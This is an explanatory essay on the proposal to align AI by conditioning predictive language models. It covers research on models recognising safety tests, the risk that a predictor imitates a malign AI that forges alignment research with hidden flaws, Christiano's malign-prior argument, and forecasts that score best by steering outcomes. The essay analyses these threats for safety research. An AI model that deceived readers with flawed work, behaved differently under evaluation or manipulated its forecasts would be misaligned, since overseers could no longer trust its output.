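The model might instead predict a counterfactual present, a version of today's world in which someone has posted an article dated 2050. All its training text predates some cut-off, so an invented date may be a better explanation than a document from the future. But the training data span many years, and developers sometimes train an existing model on newer text, so a good predictor should not rule out later documents.

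Hubinger and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. When they asked for text from a future date, the model tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. They also showed it newspaper excerpts with different dates and asked whether each was authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But the pattern was irregular, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and a report on midterm elections in a year that had none, so it may simply have been poor at judging newspaper articles. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only weakly that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

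They did not decide whether it would be better to have the model predict the present or the future. A model confined to the present can give only results that someone might plausibly have produced by now, even if it is capable of more. A sudden breakthrough today is also so unlikely that the model may infer a strange explanation for it. A breakthrough is less surprising in a predicted future, but the future probably contains more powerful AIs, whose writing people may not want to read.

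If developers want real forecasts, they could train on documents in order of date, so that the model is always predicting text newer than anything it has seen. The gap between the text it has seen and the text it predicts is hard to choose, because short gaps teach the model to predict only slightly ahead and long gaps leave few examples to learn from. Developers could also attach the true date and web address to every training document, then ask the model for a page from a reliable site with a future date. Hubinger and colleagues advise never attaching a false label during training, because the model would then learn that labels can be false.

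### When the likeliest continuation is useless

A predictor can predict perfectly and still return something useless, for example by predicting fiction. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' joke. Adding observations to the prompt can distinguish the two. It might show that the page was not posted on 1 April, that it was still up days later, and that alignment researchers had published signed statements saying the solution works.

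Conditioning can also fail when the model infers that the text is a prompt. Its training data contain many prompts written for language models, so if the text is odd enough, the best explanation may be that someone is prompting a model. The most likely continuation may then be more of the prompt. A user who describes a brilliant paper in the hope of getting its contents would instead get a longer description.

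The model may also infer that it wrote the text itself, a natural inference during ordinary generation because the program feeds each token the model produces back into it. If it does, whatever it writes next correctly predicts its own output, so the aim of accurate prediction no longer determines what it writes.

Hubinger and colleagues also worry about observations that don't fit together. If a video subtly breaks the laws of physics, the model may predict the next scene of an animated film. The people in the predicted world may also notice that something is wrong. For example, someone could try to run a company by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates, with real business decisions as the questions. The predicted Gates might work out from the questions that he is in a simulation, and it is unclear what he would do then.

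There are two possible remedies for prompts and self-generated text. Developers could disguise the condition so well that the model can't distinguish it from a real document. Or they could hope that training produces a model that detects it is being prompted and still predicts what would follow if the observation were real. Hubinger and colleagues thought disguise was unlikely to work, because some things are much easier to check than to make. For example, it is easy to check whether two numbers multiply to give RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge, but far harder to find them. A real document from the future might contain those two numbers, which someone faking one couldn't supply.

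They expected AI companies to solve these problems for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends its prompt is hard to sell. They were largely right, but companies did it through post-training, and the resulting models may no longer be conditioned predictors.

### Whether models recognise an artificial situation

Research from 2025 and 2026 on whether models can tell safety tests from real use is also relevant to the idea of disguise. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They showed these to 12 recent models and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a test. They then measured how often a randomly chosen test received a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5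 is chance and 1 is perfect recognition, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

Models can also notice that they are being tested without being asked to check. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used simple classifiers to detect the difference between tests and real use in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3.

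Having another AI write the observations does not obviously help. Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed. All the judging models rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The differences remained after the judging model rewrote the last nine messages of each conversation. Generated text evidently carries traces of its source, and a predictor could use them to infer that an observation is artificial.

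These results support the doubts about disguise, but they don't test the proposal directly. The models had all been through post-training, and a conversation with a chatbot is a prompt whether or not it is a test. Li and colleagues also measured what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they recognise without being asked. They did not test whether the models acted on what they recognised. A model could identify a condition as invented and still predict faithfully from it, which is what Hubinger and colleagues hoped training would produce.

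### A ceiling at what people could do

Conditioning a predictor on better work yields human authors only up to a limit that Hubinger and colleagues call "max human", which is what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. Beyond that level, the best explanation for the work is that an AI did it, and that AI may be malign. They discuss conditions that would make other AIs less likely, but these can only bring the safe limit closer to max human. They say the method can't align systems of unlimited ability.

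The limit in practice is lower than the definition suggests, because it depends on what is likely as well as what is possible. Suppose the model gives a 1 percent probability to people finding a certain proof this year and 20 percent to an AI finding it, with no chance of both. Conditioning on the proof appearing then makes an AI author about 95 percent likely, even though people could have found it. The safe limit therefore falls as AI improves, unless the condition also makes AI authors less likely.

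This is why Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking for more than the model can deliver. Asking for a complete solution to alignment makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI, and if the model is too weak to produce the solution, the user takes on that added risk for no benefit. They suggest writing a series of conditions, each less likely than the one before, measuring the quality of the output for each, and stopping where the quality stops improving.

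### The case that this would be enough

A safe method does little good if developers can get much more from unsafe ones, so Hubinger and colleagues also had to argue that theirs was competitive. In early 2023, most of the computation used to train a language model went into pre-training. They guessed that later training mainly brought out abilities the model already had. If so, careful conditioning would need no new kind of model and would cost little extra.

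They then asked whether a model predicting people could match an agent. People make long-term plans, as agents do, so a predictor of people can produce them too. They were less confident about long chains of reasoning. People divide a problem into parts that suit human abilities, and a model with different strengths might do better by dividing it differently. A predictor also uses some of its capacity to choose between synonyms and get the formatting right, though they expected this waste to shrink as models improved. Selling the result as an assistant posed another problem, because a model that predicts a person will claim to be a person. They suggested that a second model could rewrite the answers.

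Predicted researchers have an advantage over real ones because they only need to find an answer, which people in the real world can then use. Even a model that predicted just one researcher, always well rested and in a good mood, could help by producing the work that person would do over a long run of their best days.

They bet that the first models able to change the world would have useful abilities below the human maximum, and that people could use those abilities to align stronger, later models. The bet also required speed and discipline. Once a powerful predictor exists, other companies, or careless employees of the same one, could soon use it dangerously, because trying a reckless prompt takes almost no effort.

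### What AI had done by late 2026

AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand the proof.

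The invariant subspace problem followed in December. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation has an eigenvector, a direction it does not turn, so it maps the line through that vector into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that the problem is about what happens in infinitely many dimensions. The precise question is whether every bounded linear transformation on a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space, must map some closed subspace other than the zero point and the whole space into itself. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation with no such subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes rebuilding the computer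 version of the proof, which passed three separate proof checkers.

These results don't strictly exceed the ceiling, which depends on what people could do, not on what they have done. An ideal team with five years might have found the same counterexample. Claude's earlier result on the Riemann zeros was probably within human reach, since it combined methods mathematicians had already published. But given decades of failure, a good predictor should assign a low probability to people solving the invariant subspace problem in any particular year. By late 2026 it would also have evidence that AIs were solving such problems. A prompt that simply presented the solution would therefore point to an AI author, and the method would have to treat the prompt as unsafe.

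The bet also assumed that developers would get the most out of their models by having them predict people, but developers used them differently. In the August work on the Riemann zeros, copies of Claude built on and checked one another's output. Hubinger and colleagues had warned against feeding a predictor's output back into it, because this makes the predictor more likely to predict text written by an AI. A developer who followed their rules would have had to give up this way of working while competitors used it.

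Ignoring the ceiling is easier to justify in mathematics, because a proof checker can confirm a result no matter who produced it. No such program can check a proposed solution to alignment, so whose work the model was predicting would still matter for alignment research, which Hubinger and colleagues most wanted.

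## When the predictor imitates a dangerous AI

A predictor asked for better work than people are likely to produce will imitate an AI author instead of a human one. Hubinger and colleagues considered this one of the main dangers of their proposal. The imitated AI may be harmless, but it may also be malign, meaning that it pursues goals harmful to people and may deceive them. In that case, the accurate prediction is whatever the malign AI would want its readers to see.

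### From strong chess to a malign author

Suppose someone asks a predictor for the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, such a game had most likely been played by exceptional people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expected the same shift in other kinds of work as AI improved. They also expected AIs to write a growing share of the internet, which would make an AI author more likely even for ordinary text.

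A version of GPT-3.5 showed a hint of this. Given the title "The future of AI" and set to always pick the most probable token, it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." When the prompt asked for the author at the start of the article, the model named Sophia instead. The text of the article may therefore have counted as evidence of an AI author, or such a line may appear at the end mostly in articles by AIs. OpenAI had post-trained this model, which may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI, and the same prompt later produced different text. The sample shows that a model can attribute its own text to an AI, but not how often this happens.

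The danger begins when the predicted AI has a reason to mislead. Suppose the prompt indicates that a full solution to the alignment problem is published one year from now. People are very unlikely to find one so soon. A deceptive AI is also unlikely to have published a fake solution to manipulate its readers, but a good predictor has to compare the two probabilities. The AI's task would be fairly easy, since it would only have to publish work that would mislead people in the present if a predictor showed it to them.

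A predictor can imitate a dangerous AI even if its training data contains no text by one. The model only has to assign some probability to such an AI existing, and every request that people would struggle to meet raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected predictors to start imitating malign superintelligences before any had been built.

### How unlikely a request can be

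Bayes' rule shows how quickly the risk grows. Let π be the probability, before the prompt, that a hidden malign AI exists and can fake any observation. Let *q* be the probability that people produce the requested text if there is no such AI. The hidden AI produces the text with probability 1, because it anticipates the request and fakes whatever the request calls for. Then

P(malign AI | text) = π / (π + (1 − π)*q*)

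If π is 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Chance that people produce the text (*q*) | Chance that the malign AI produced it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The two explanations are equally likely when *q* is about equal to π. If people are less likely to produce the text than the hidden AI is to exist, the predictor will usually write as the AI. Adding evidence to the prompt doesn't prevent this. Signed endorsements from well-known researchers, for example, make a request more specific, which lowers *q*, and an AI that can fake anything can fake the endorsements too.

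A cautious user has to stay well above the floor. To keep the risk below some level *r*, the request must satisfy

*q* ≥ π(1 − *r*) / ((1 − π)*r*)

If the probability of a hidden AI, π, is only 1 in 10,000, then keeping the risk of a malign author to 1 percent requires *q*, the probability that people would have produced the output anyway, to be about 99 times π, or roughly 1 in 100. Keeping the risk to 0.1 percent requires *q* to be about 1 in 10, so a user who accepts no more risk than that can ask only for things that people had at least about a 10 percent chance of producing.

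The calculation follows *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022; evhub is Hubinger's username). In their version, the lowest acceptable probability also depends on how good the alternative is. If some other plan has a 50 percent chance of success, nobody should use a condition less likely than about 1 in 10,000. If the other plan has a 10 percent chance, the limit falls to about 1 in 90,000, because the user has less to lose. They expected sensible users to use conditions far more likely than either limit.

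The risk depends on the model's own estimate of π, which users may not know. Uncertainty about what other AI companies have built could make this estimate quite high by the time anyone has a predictor this powerful. Using a predictor can also raise the estimate. If people start doing strange things on its advice, records of those actions become evidence that something is manipulating events, which affects later predictions.

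### What the floor assumes

The result depends on several assumptions, most of which james.lucassen and evhub state openly:

- A malign AI may already exist without anyone having noticed.
- It wants influence in worlds where it does not exist, and it knows that people there consult predictors.
- It can guess what they will condition on and arrange for the data to match.
- A single sample of its writing is enough to cause disaster.

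The AI's motive is the oddest of these, because an AI that has secretly taken over its world has no obvious reason to spend time forging alignment research. james.lucassen and evhub suggest that it might suspect it is in a simulation, and that a thousand years of forgery would use little of the resources of an AI that controls whole galaxies. Many malign AIs might still not bother. The formula can allow for this, since π only has to include the AIs that would, but π could then be much smaller than the probability that some malign AI exists.

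Adam Jermyn, who later co-wrote the 2023 paper, questioned the assumption of perfect guessing in a comment. If the AI matches the user's condition only with probability *s*, the floor falls from about π to about *s*π. If *s* is 1 in 100, a request with a *q* of 1 in 10,000 carries a risk of about 1 percent instead of 50 percent. Jermyn suggested choosing at random among many equally useful conditions, such as a thousand weather patterns that would each shift politics in the desired direction.

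Lucassen replied with an example in which four useful events each have a probability of 1/8 and no two can happen together. If the user picks one at random, the AI has a 1/4 chance of having faked the right one, which doubles the odds of a malign AI. Conditioning on any one of the four happening, which has a probability of 1/2, would also double the odds, so randomising gains nothing here over making a less specific request. Jermyn accepted this, and Lucassen added that more complicated cases might turn out differently. The 2023 paper acknowledges that no AI could anticipate every condition exactly, so the calculation probably overstates the risk for a given π.

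### Safe only where the world was already safe

A malign AI could also arise between the present and the date of the predicted text. Suppose a predictor assigns a 30 percent probability to a malign AI taking over by 2050, and a user asks for alignment research from that year. Even if nothing else in the prompt is surprising, there is about a 30 percent chance that the text comes from a world the AI controls.

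If the predictor is right, the real world faces the same 30 percent chance. This is why Hubinger and colleagues remark that the method is safe only if the world was going to be safe anyway. People can safely read predictions of the future if malign AIs are unlikely to arise, but they need those predictions more when malign AIs are likely and the predictions can't be trusted. Without some further step, the method does not lower the overall risk.

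The position is better if the danger lies mostly in the future and users do not predict very far ahead. james.lucassen and evhub compare predicting a success with trying to achieve it in reality. Let *n* be the probability that the predicted world contains no malign AI, and let *c* be the chance that the plan succeeds without interference. A predicted success is then genuine with probability

*nc* / (*nc* + 1 − *n*)

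This exceeds *c* whenever *n* exceeds 1/(2 − *c*). For a plan with almost no chance of success, *n* only has to exceed about one half. If *n* is 0.9999 and *c* is 1 in 100, the predicted success is genuine 99 percent of the time, while the real attempt would succeed 1 percent of the time. For a plan that will probably work, with *c* at 0.9, *n* has to exceed 0.91, and people may do better to just carry out the plan.

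This comparison favors prediction because it assumes that a genuine predicted solution would certainly work in reality, and it leaves out AIs that arise during the predicted period. Asking for ten years of research may be acceptable where asking for a thousand would not be. The comparison does show that a remedy must get the model to predict a world with less danger from AI than the real one.

### Conditioning against malign AIs

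The most direct remedy is to describe a world in which nobody can build advanced AI. The prompt could include news that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, that computing has become very expensive, or even that a nuclear war has set civilisation back but some alignment researchers survived. These events only have to be reasonably likely according to the model and give people time to work, so they can be ones that nobody wants to happen.

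Such a condition is itself improbable, which offsets some of its benefit. Suppose the war has a probability of 1 in 100 and the surviving researchers then have a 1 in 10 chance of solving the problem, for a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. A hidden AI that already exists could fake both the war reports and the research, so with π still at 1 in 10,000 the risk is about 9 percent. If the solution had only a 1 in 10,000 chance without the war, the condition lowers the risk from 50 percent, but it does not lower the floor. The model might also have learned that such a war is far less likely than people suppose. If the war's probability were 1 in 100,000, the same request would carry a 99 percent risk. Predicting only the near future reduces the chance that someone builds a malign AI in the meantime, but it also makes a sudden solution less likely.

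A model trained only on older data might start with a lower π. If it gave the hidden AI a probability of 1 in a million, a request with a *q* of 1 in 10,000 would carry a risk of only 1 percent. But leaving out recent data would also make the model less capable. Developers could instead train on all the data and ask about an altered past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. But a model trained on data up to 2022 has plenty of evidence that no such war happened, so it might infer that the prompt is fiction or that an AI has tampered with the records. A situationally aware model, one that has inferred what it is, might also give more weight to histories that lead to its own creation. In the comments on *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, an earlier post in this line of work, its author was still worried about how to place future research in the past without making a malicious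 AI the best explanation for it.

Another approach accepts that the author may be an AI and tries to make it an aligned one, which adds a second innocent explanation to the calculation. If people have a one-in-a-million chance of producing some text but an aligned AI has a 1 in 100 chance, the probability of a malign author falls from 99 percent to about 1 percent. This approach requires knowing which way of building AI would produce an aligned one, and people who knew that could build it themselves. It could still help to condition the model on a world with more cooperation and closer scrutiny than the real one. Conditioning on a report that some technique worked would also raise the probability that it works, provided the model's other evidence was inconclusive. If the model has good evidence that the technique fails, the same report suggests a mistake or a deception. Hubinger and colleagues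 thought this remedy was better as a backstop than as the main plan.

Conditioning might also help expose a deceptive AI. *Conditioning Generative Models*, the post that began the series, considers a predicted agent named Alice whose output looks aligned. Hubinger had asked whether a different prompt could show what Alice is really like, such as one announcing that DeepMind has perfect tools for detecting deception and will reward any model that confesses first. The weakness is that Alice would stay silent if she suspected a trick.

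Developers could also remove all AI writing from the training data. The model would read about AIs but never see their output, and might learn that its data includes only what people write. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that a filter could catch everything, and if some AI text gets through, a rule of never predicting AI text no longer fits the data. No one understands how models generalise from the way developers collected their data, either. Hubinger and colleagues saw a possibly fatal problem even if the filter worked and the model generalised as hoped, because a malign AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants, and that text would pass any filter.

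### Many small requests, or smaller ones

A hard request can sometimes be split into easier ones. Suppose a solution needs two independent advances, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Requesting both in one run means conditioning on a one-in-a-million outcome, with a 99 percent risk that the text has a malign author. Requesting them in separate runs lowers the risk to about 9 percent per run. If those risks are independent, there is about an 83 percent chance that neither text has a malign author. Shorter runs also leave less time for a new AI to arise in the predicted world.

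The risk adds up over many runs, however. If each run has an independent 1 percent chance of imitating a malign author, the chance that at least one of 100 runs does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The total risk would be lower if the individual risks were correlated. This could happen if the model already has good evidence about whether malign AIs are behind such texts, even though its users don't know what that evidence shows. The runs would then tend to be safe or unsafe together, and the total risk would stay near 1 percent however many there were. james.lucassen and evhub point out that a malign AI could weaken this protection by hiding its traces from the internet, which would leave the model uncertain and the runs less correlated. A majority vote among the runs helps only if a single malign text does no harm.

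The warning against feeding a predictor's output back into it also applies to joining the runs end to end. A year's worth of research is much less likely to appear all at once than over a year, so each step lowers the prompt's probability toward the floor. This rules out many schemes for breaking a large problem into steps, because most problems have parts that depend on earlier answers.

The remaining option is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a fairly modest request, asking the model how to condition it safely. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment, so the model is more likely to predict an answer written by a human, though users would still need some reason to trust it. But a developer who gets less out of each model needs a stronger model to do the same work, which brings its own dangers.

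Another option is to accept a malign AI's writing only in a form that can do no harm, such as a proof that a computer can check. Hubinger and colleagues objected that almost nothing people want from a powerful AI can take this form. They also expected any checking system to have weaknesses, especially if people ever read the text.

### When the data might come from a simulation

The hidden AI in these calculations exists in the same world as the people it deceives. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a predictor that infers that its whole training set comes from a simulation run by someone else. It might then predict that the world will carry on normally until the simulators intervene. A future malign AI that ran many such simulations to influence the predictor could make it output almost anything. The researchers call this anthropic capture because the predictor is reasoning about its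 own place in the world, which philosophers call anthropic reasoning.

A model might assign a high probability to a simulation before it sees any prompt, or a strange prompt might raise that probability. For example, a user might condition on a random number generator producing one particular lucky result, which is more likely if someone has arranged it. The probability of a simulation therefore sets another floor on how unlikely a condition can safely be. Neither moving the prompt to the past nor adding evidence lowers this floor, since anything the user describes could also happen in a simulation.

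The outcome depends on how the network represents its camera, meaning the process that produces its data. A predictor with fixed physical cameras predicts a particular process in the world, such as whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. A simulated copy of those websites is a different camera, so it doesn't affect the prediction. A general inductor considers many ways its data could have arisen, possibly including every process a computer could carry out, and weights each by how well it fits the data. Simulations are then among the candidates even if no developer considered them.

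Training does not determine which of these a network becomes, because both could predict the training data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that a network would not spend capacity on simulations that never improve its predictions. But they thought the general inductor might be simpler to represent, since it needs no built-in definition of a real camera. They suggested making data collection as simple as possible, or training a separate model of the camera under strong pressure to compute quickly, because that pressure might rule out a search over every possible explanation. They thought developers would need tools for inspecting the network's internals to be confident of the result.

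### Christiano's malign universal prior

The worry about general inductors goes back to an argument that Paul Christiano made in 2016. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting that no computer can fully carry out. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight of

2^(−length of the program in bits)

so that each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are the universal prior. For any sequence of bits that some program generates, the number of wrong predictions has a limit, which depends on the length of the shortest such program. The method therefore gets nearly everything right in the long run. However, the limit allows a few errors, and they could come at the moments that matter most.

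*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use very close to conditioning. People want to know what someone would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, so they have an inductor predict it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) considers programs that could make such a prediction. One simulates the person and the surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe and picks out what the person types. This second program may be shorter, because the early universe could be simpler to describe than a room, and the prior does not depend on how long a program runs. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types.

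If the laws of the other universe are simple enough, the third program could be the shortest. The inhabitants of that universe might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior, and that their own world has some weight in it. They could then predict accurately for long enough to keep that weight, and give a false answer when someone is about to make an important decision. For instance, if someone asked what program to run next, the inhabitants might answer with one that serves their own goals.

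The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. Xu roughly estimates that describing the game, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a place to read the output might take 10 to 1,000 bytes, while describing a world in which someone uses the universal prior for an important decision might take a million. The game's inhabitants also have an advantage over an honest program, because they can ignore worlds where nobody makes such decisions and concentrate on the few where their answer would matter.

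Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program contains only some simple laws, and the inhabitants those laws produce come up with the plan to deceive. Inhabitants of different universes might want different things, but their influence would not necessarily cancel out, because one simple universe could outweigh the others on any given decision.

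Michael Cohen makes a more basic objection in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants can't see their program's output or tell which part of their world affects it. In Cohen's example of a small machine, there are 3⁸⁰ possible sets of output rules, and all of them look the same from inside. The inhabitants can infer at most that their world has matched some data so far. That is a good reason to leave everything as it is, because tampering could end their simulation for an uncertain gain elsewhere.

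Christiano answered in the comments that the honest explanation has the same problem, because very few output rules would read the data from one particular camera on Earth. A civilisation trying to be read could send its message in many ways at once, for example through enormous arrangements of matter or the highest-energy events in its universe, and these would probably match more of the possible rules. He called this a tentative conclusion that new considerations could overturn. The disagreement is about which output rules are simplest, and nobody knows how to measure that.

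In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth described a different doubt. He had argued that if the universal prior is the right way to reason, and it gives real weight to being in a simulation, then people should take that possibility just as seriously. The prediction would then be correct reasoning, with no attack to defend against. Wyeth has since moved some way towards Christiano's view. A commenter on the post suggested that the problem may be more about decisions than beliefs, since someone who suspects a simulation can still refuse to do what the simulators want. Hubinger and colleagues had considered a predictor that ignores simulators in this way, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but they thought it would have to be something like an agent, which they were trying to avoid.

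Language models are also very different from Solomonoff induction. Christiano's argument needs programs that can run for as long as a civilisation takes to evolve, whereas a neural network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't simulate a universe to see what the inhabitants decide. Anthropic capture needs less computation, because a model could represent the idea that someone is simulating its data, as a person can, and guess what the simulators would want. The universal prior argument therefore shows that ideal prediction need not be safe, but gives little evidence about how likely the problem is in a real network.

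### Whether a poor imitation would be dangerous

A predictor that is no smarter than a person can only guess at what a superintelligence would write. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could still be dangerous. They compared such a predictor to a human alignment researcher trying as hard as possible to act as a malign superintelligence would. That researcher's advice would be untrustworthy, and several hundred such researchers might endanger everyone. The model could write a safety plan with a deliberate flaw using only ordinary technical skill and the idea that malign AIs could exist and would try to do harm.

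One objection is that the calculation treats a single malign sample as fatal, which makes sense only if the text is extraordinarily persuasive or contains a flaw that nobody can find. A weak model can't write such a text, just as it can't find a grandmaster's moves. Readers could also have other people check the text, and they might spot the deception. Hubinger and colleagues themselves suggest that a clumsy imitation of a deceptive AI could serve as a warning, if models can attempt the imitation before they can do it well enough to cause harm, but they think it would be very risky to cause this deliberately.

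The size of the danger therefore depends on how well people can check the model's output. A weak imitator's work needs careful review, as a dishonest colleague's would, and such imitators are more dangerous in large numbers or with direct access to computers. The assumption that one sample is fatal fits only a much stronger model. A model as good at alignment research as the systems of late 2026 are at mathematics could hide a flaw in its work that readers would be unlikely to find.

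## Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor that never imitates a malign AI can still do harm, because people act on its predictions. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting machine built only to be accurate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* recounts how the narrator realises that stocks will move in whichever direction the machine forecasts. Several forecasts could therefore come true, and a machine built for accuracy might give the one that makes the world easiest to predict. The narrator thinks of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

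Hubinger and colleagues gave a plainer example in their 2023 paper on conditioning. Investors train a model on old share prices and news, ask it what a share will be worth in a year, and trade on the answer. If the model predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Even if they would all have preferred a rise, each of them is better off selling after hearing the prediction.

A model that chose its predictions this way would steer the world towards an outcome nobody had asked for. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that very predictable worlds tend to be bad, since dead people are easier to predict than living people. People would refuse to carry out a plan if the forecast showed a disaster, but this only favours futures that look good to whoever reads the forecast, and people are poor judges of the distant future.

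### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome a performative prediction. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something by being said. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers train a model, deploy it, and find that its use has changed the data.

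Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, is a familiar case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip companies expected to fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. Forecasts can also help prevent what they predict. In the summer of 2014, researchers projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. The figure helped prompt an international response, and the real number was far lower.

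To describe this mathematically, let *p* be the announced probability of an event and *f*(*p*) the true probability once people have heard the announcement. If nobody reacts, *f*(*p*) is the same for every *p*. A forecast is a fixed point if

*f*(*p*) = *p*

which means that it is accurate once its own influence is counted.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions could make them wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that both answers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, the true chance cannot be below 0 when the forecast is 0, or above 1 when the forecast is 1. If the true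 chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast must therefore equal the true chance that results from it.

So a fixed point exists, but there may be several. Simon considered a pollster whose published forecast sways voters. There is always at least one forecast that would come true without changing who wins, but there may be another that would come true and elect the candidate who would have lost without a forecast. Checking the forecast against the result would not distinguish between them.

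### Why a wrong forecast can get the best score

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true probabilities, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error is one such rule. The loss is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. If the true chance is *q*, the expected loss is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures how far the forecast *p* is from the true probability *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest at *q* = 0.5 and zero when the event is certain or impossible. Normally a forecaster can only reduce the first term, so an honest forecast is best. But if the forecast changes *q*, the forecaster can also lower the loss by making the event more predictable.

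Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a town's petrol stations will run dry. The chance is 20 percent if it announces that there will be no shortage and 60 percent if it announces a certain one, because drivers rush to fill their tanks. In between, the chance rises in a straight line:

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.4*p*

If announcing a probability *p* makes an event's real chance 0.2 + 0.4*p*, the only forecast that matches the real chance once announced is 1/3. Under squared-error scoring, its expected loss is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.222. Announcing 0 makes the real chance 0.2, so that forecast is false, but its expected loss is only 0.2. No other forecast scores as well, since the expected loss simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2*p*².

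The honest forecast of 1/3 does not minimize the loss, because lowering it by one percentage point adds only about 0.00004 through inaccuracy and removes about 0.00135 by making the shortage more predictable. The dishonest forecast happens to help the town here. If the same numbers described a charity's chance of reaching its fundraising target, announcing 0 would score just as well but would hurt the charity.

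Log loss, the penalty used in pre-training, also rewards a false forecast in this example, though it never rewards a forecast of 0 for something that might happen. The forecast with the best expected score is about 0.18, which makes the real chance about 0.27.

When there are several fixed points, even a forecaster limited to accurate forecasts has a choice between futures. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank. Customers react according to

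*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be accurate. The expected loss of an accurate forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.24 at 0.6. Squared error therefore favours 0.1 over 0.6 because a run is more predictable there. Good luck for the bank, but 0.9 also has a loss of 0.09, so the score is indifferent between a probable rescue and a probable collapse. If the AI can also make inaccurate forecasts, its best choice is to announce that a run is certain. The real chance is then 94.6 percent and the loss is 0.054, lower than for any honest forecast.

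### How far the best-scoring forecast can miss

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem in general. They considered strictly proper rules, under which a forecaster with no influence on the outcome scores best only by reporting the true probabilities. For every such rule, there is some reaction *f* with a single fixed point that scores worse than another report. This can happen even when a change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the real chance, as in the petrol example, where a ten-point change causes only a four-point one.

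They also showed that these cases are typical. If *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best-scoring report. Such a fixed point can be best only if the gain from making the outcome more predictable is exactly zero there, which would be a coincidence.

The size of the error depends on how strongly people react. Let *L* be the steepest slope of *f*. For squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring report satisfies

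|*p* − *f*(*p*)| ≤ *L* × |*p* − ½|

and if *L* is below 1, its distance from the only fixed point *p*\* satisfies

|*p* − *p*\*| ≤ *L*/(1 − *L*) × |*p* − ½|

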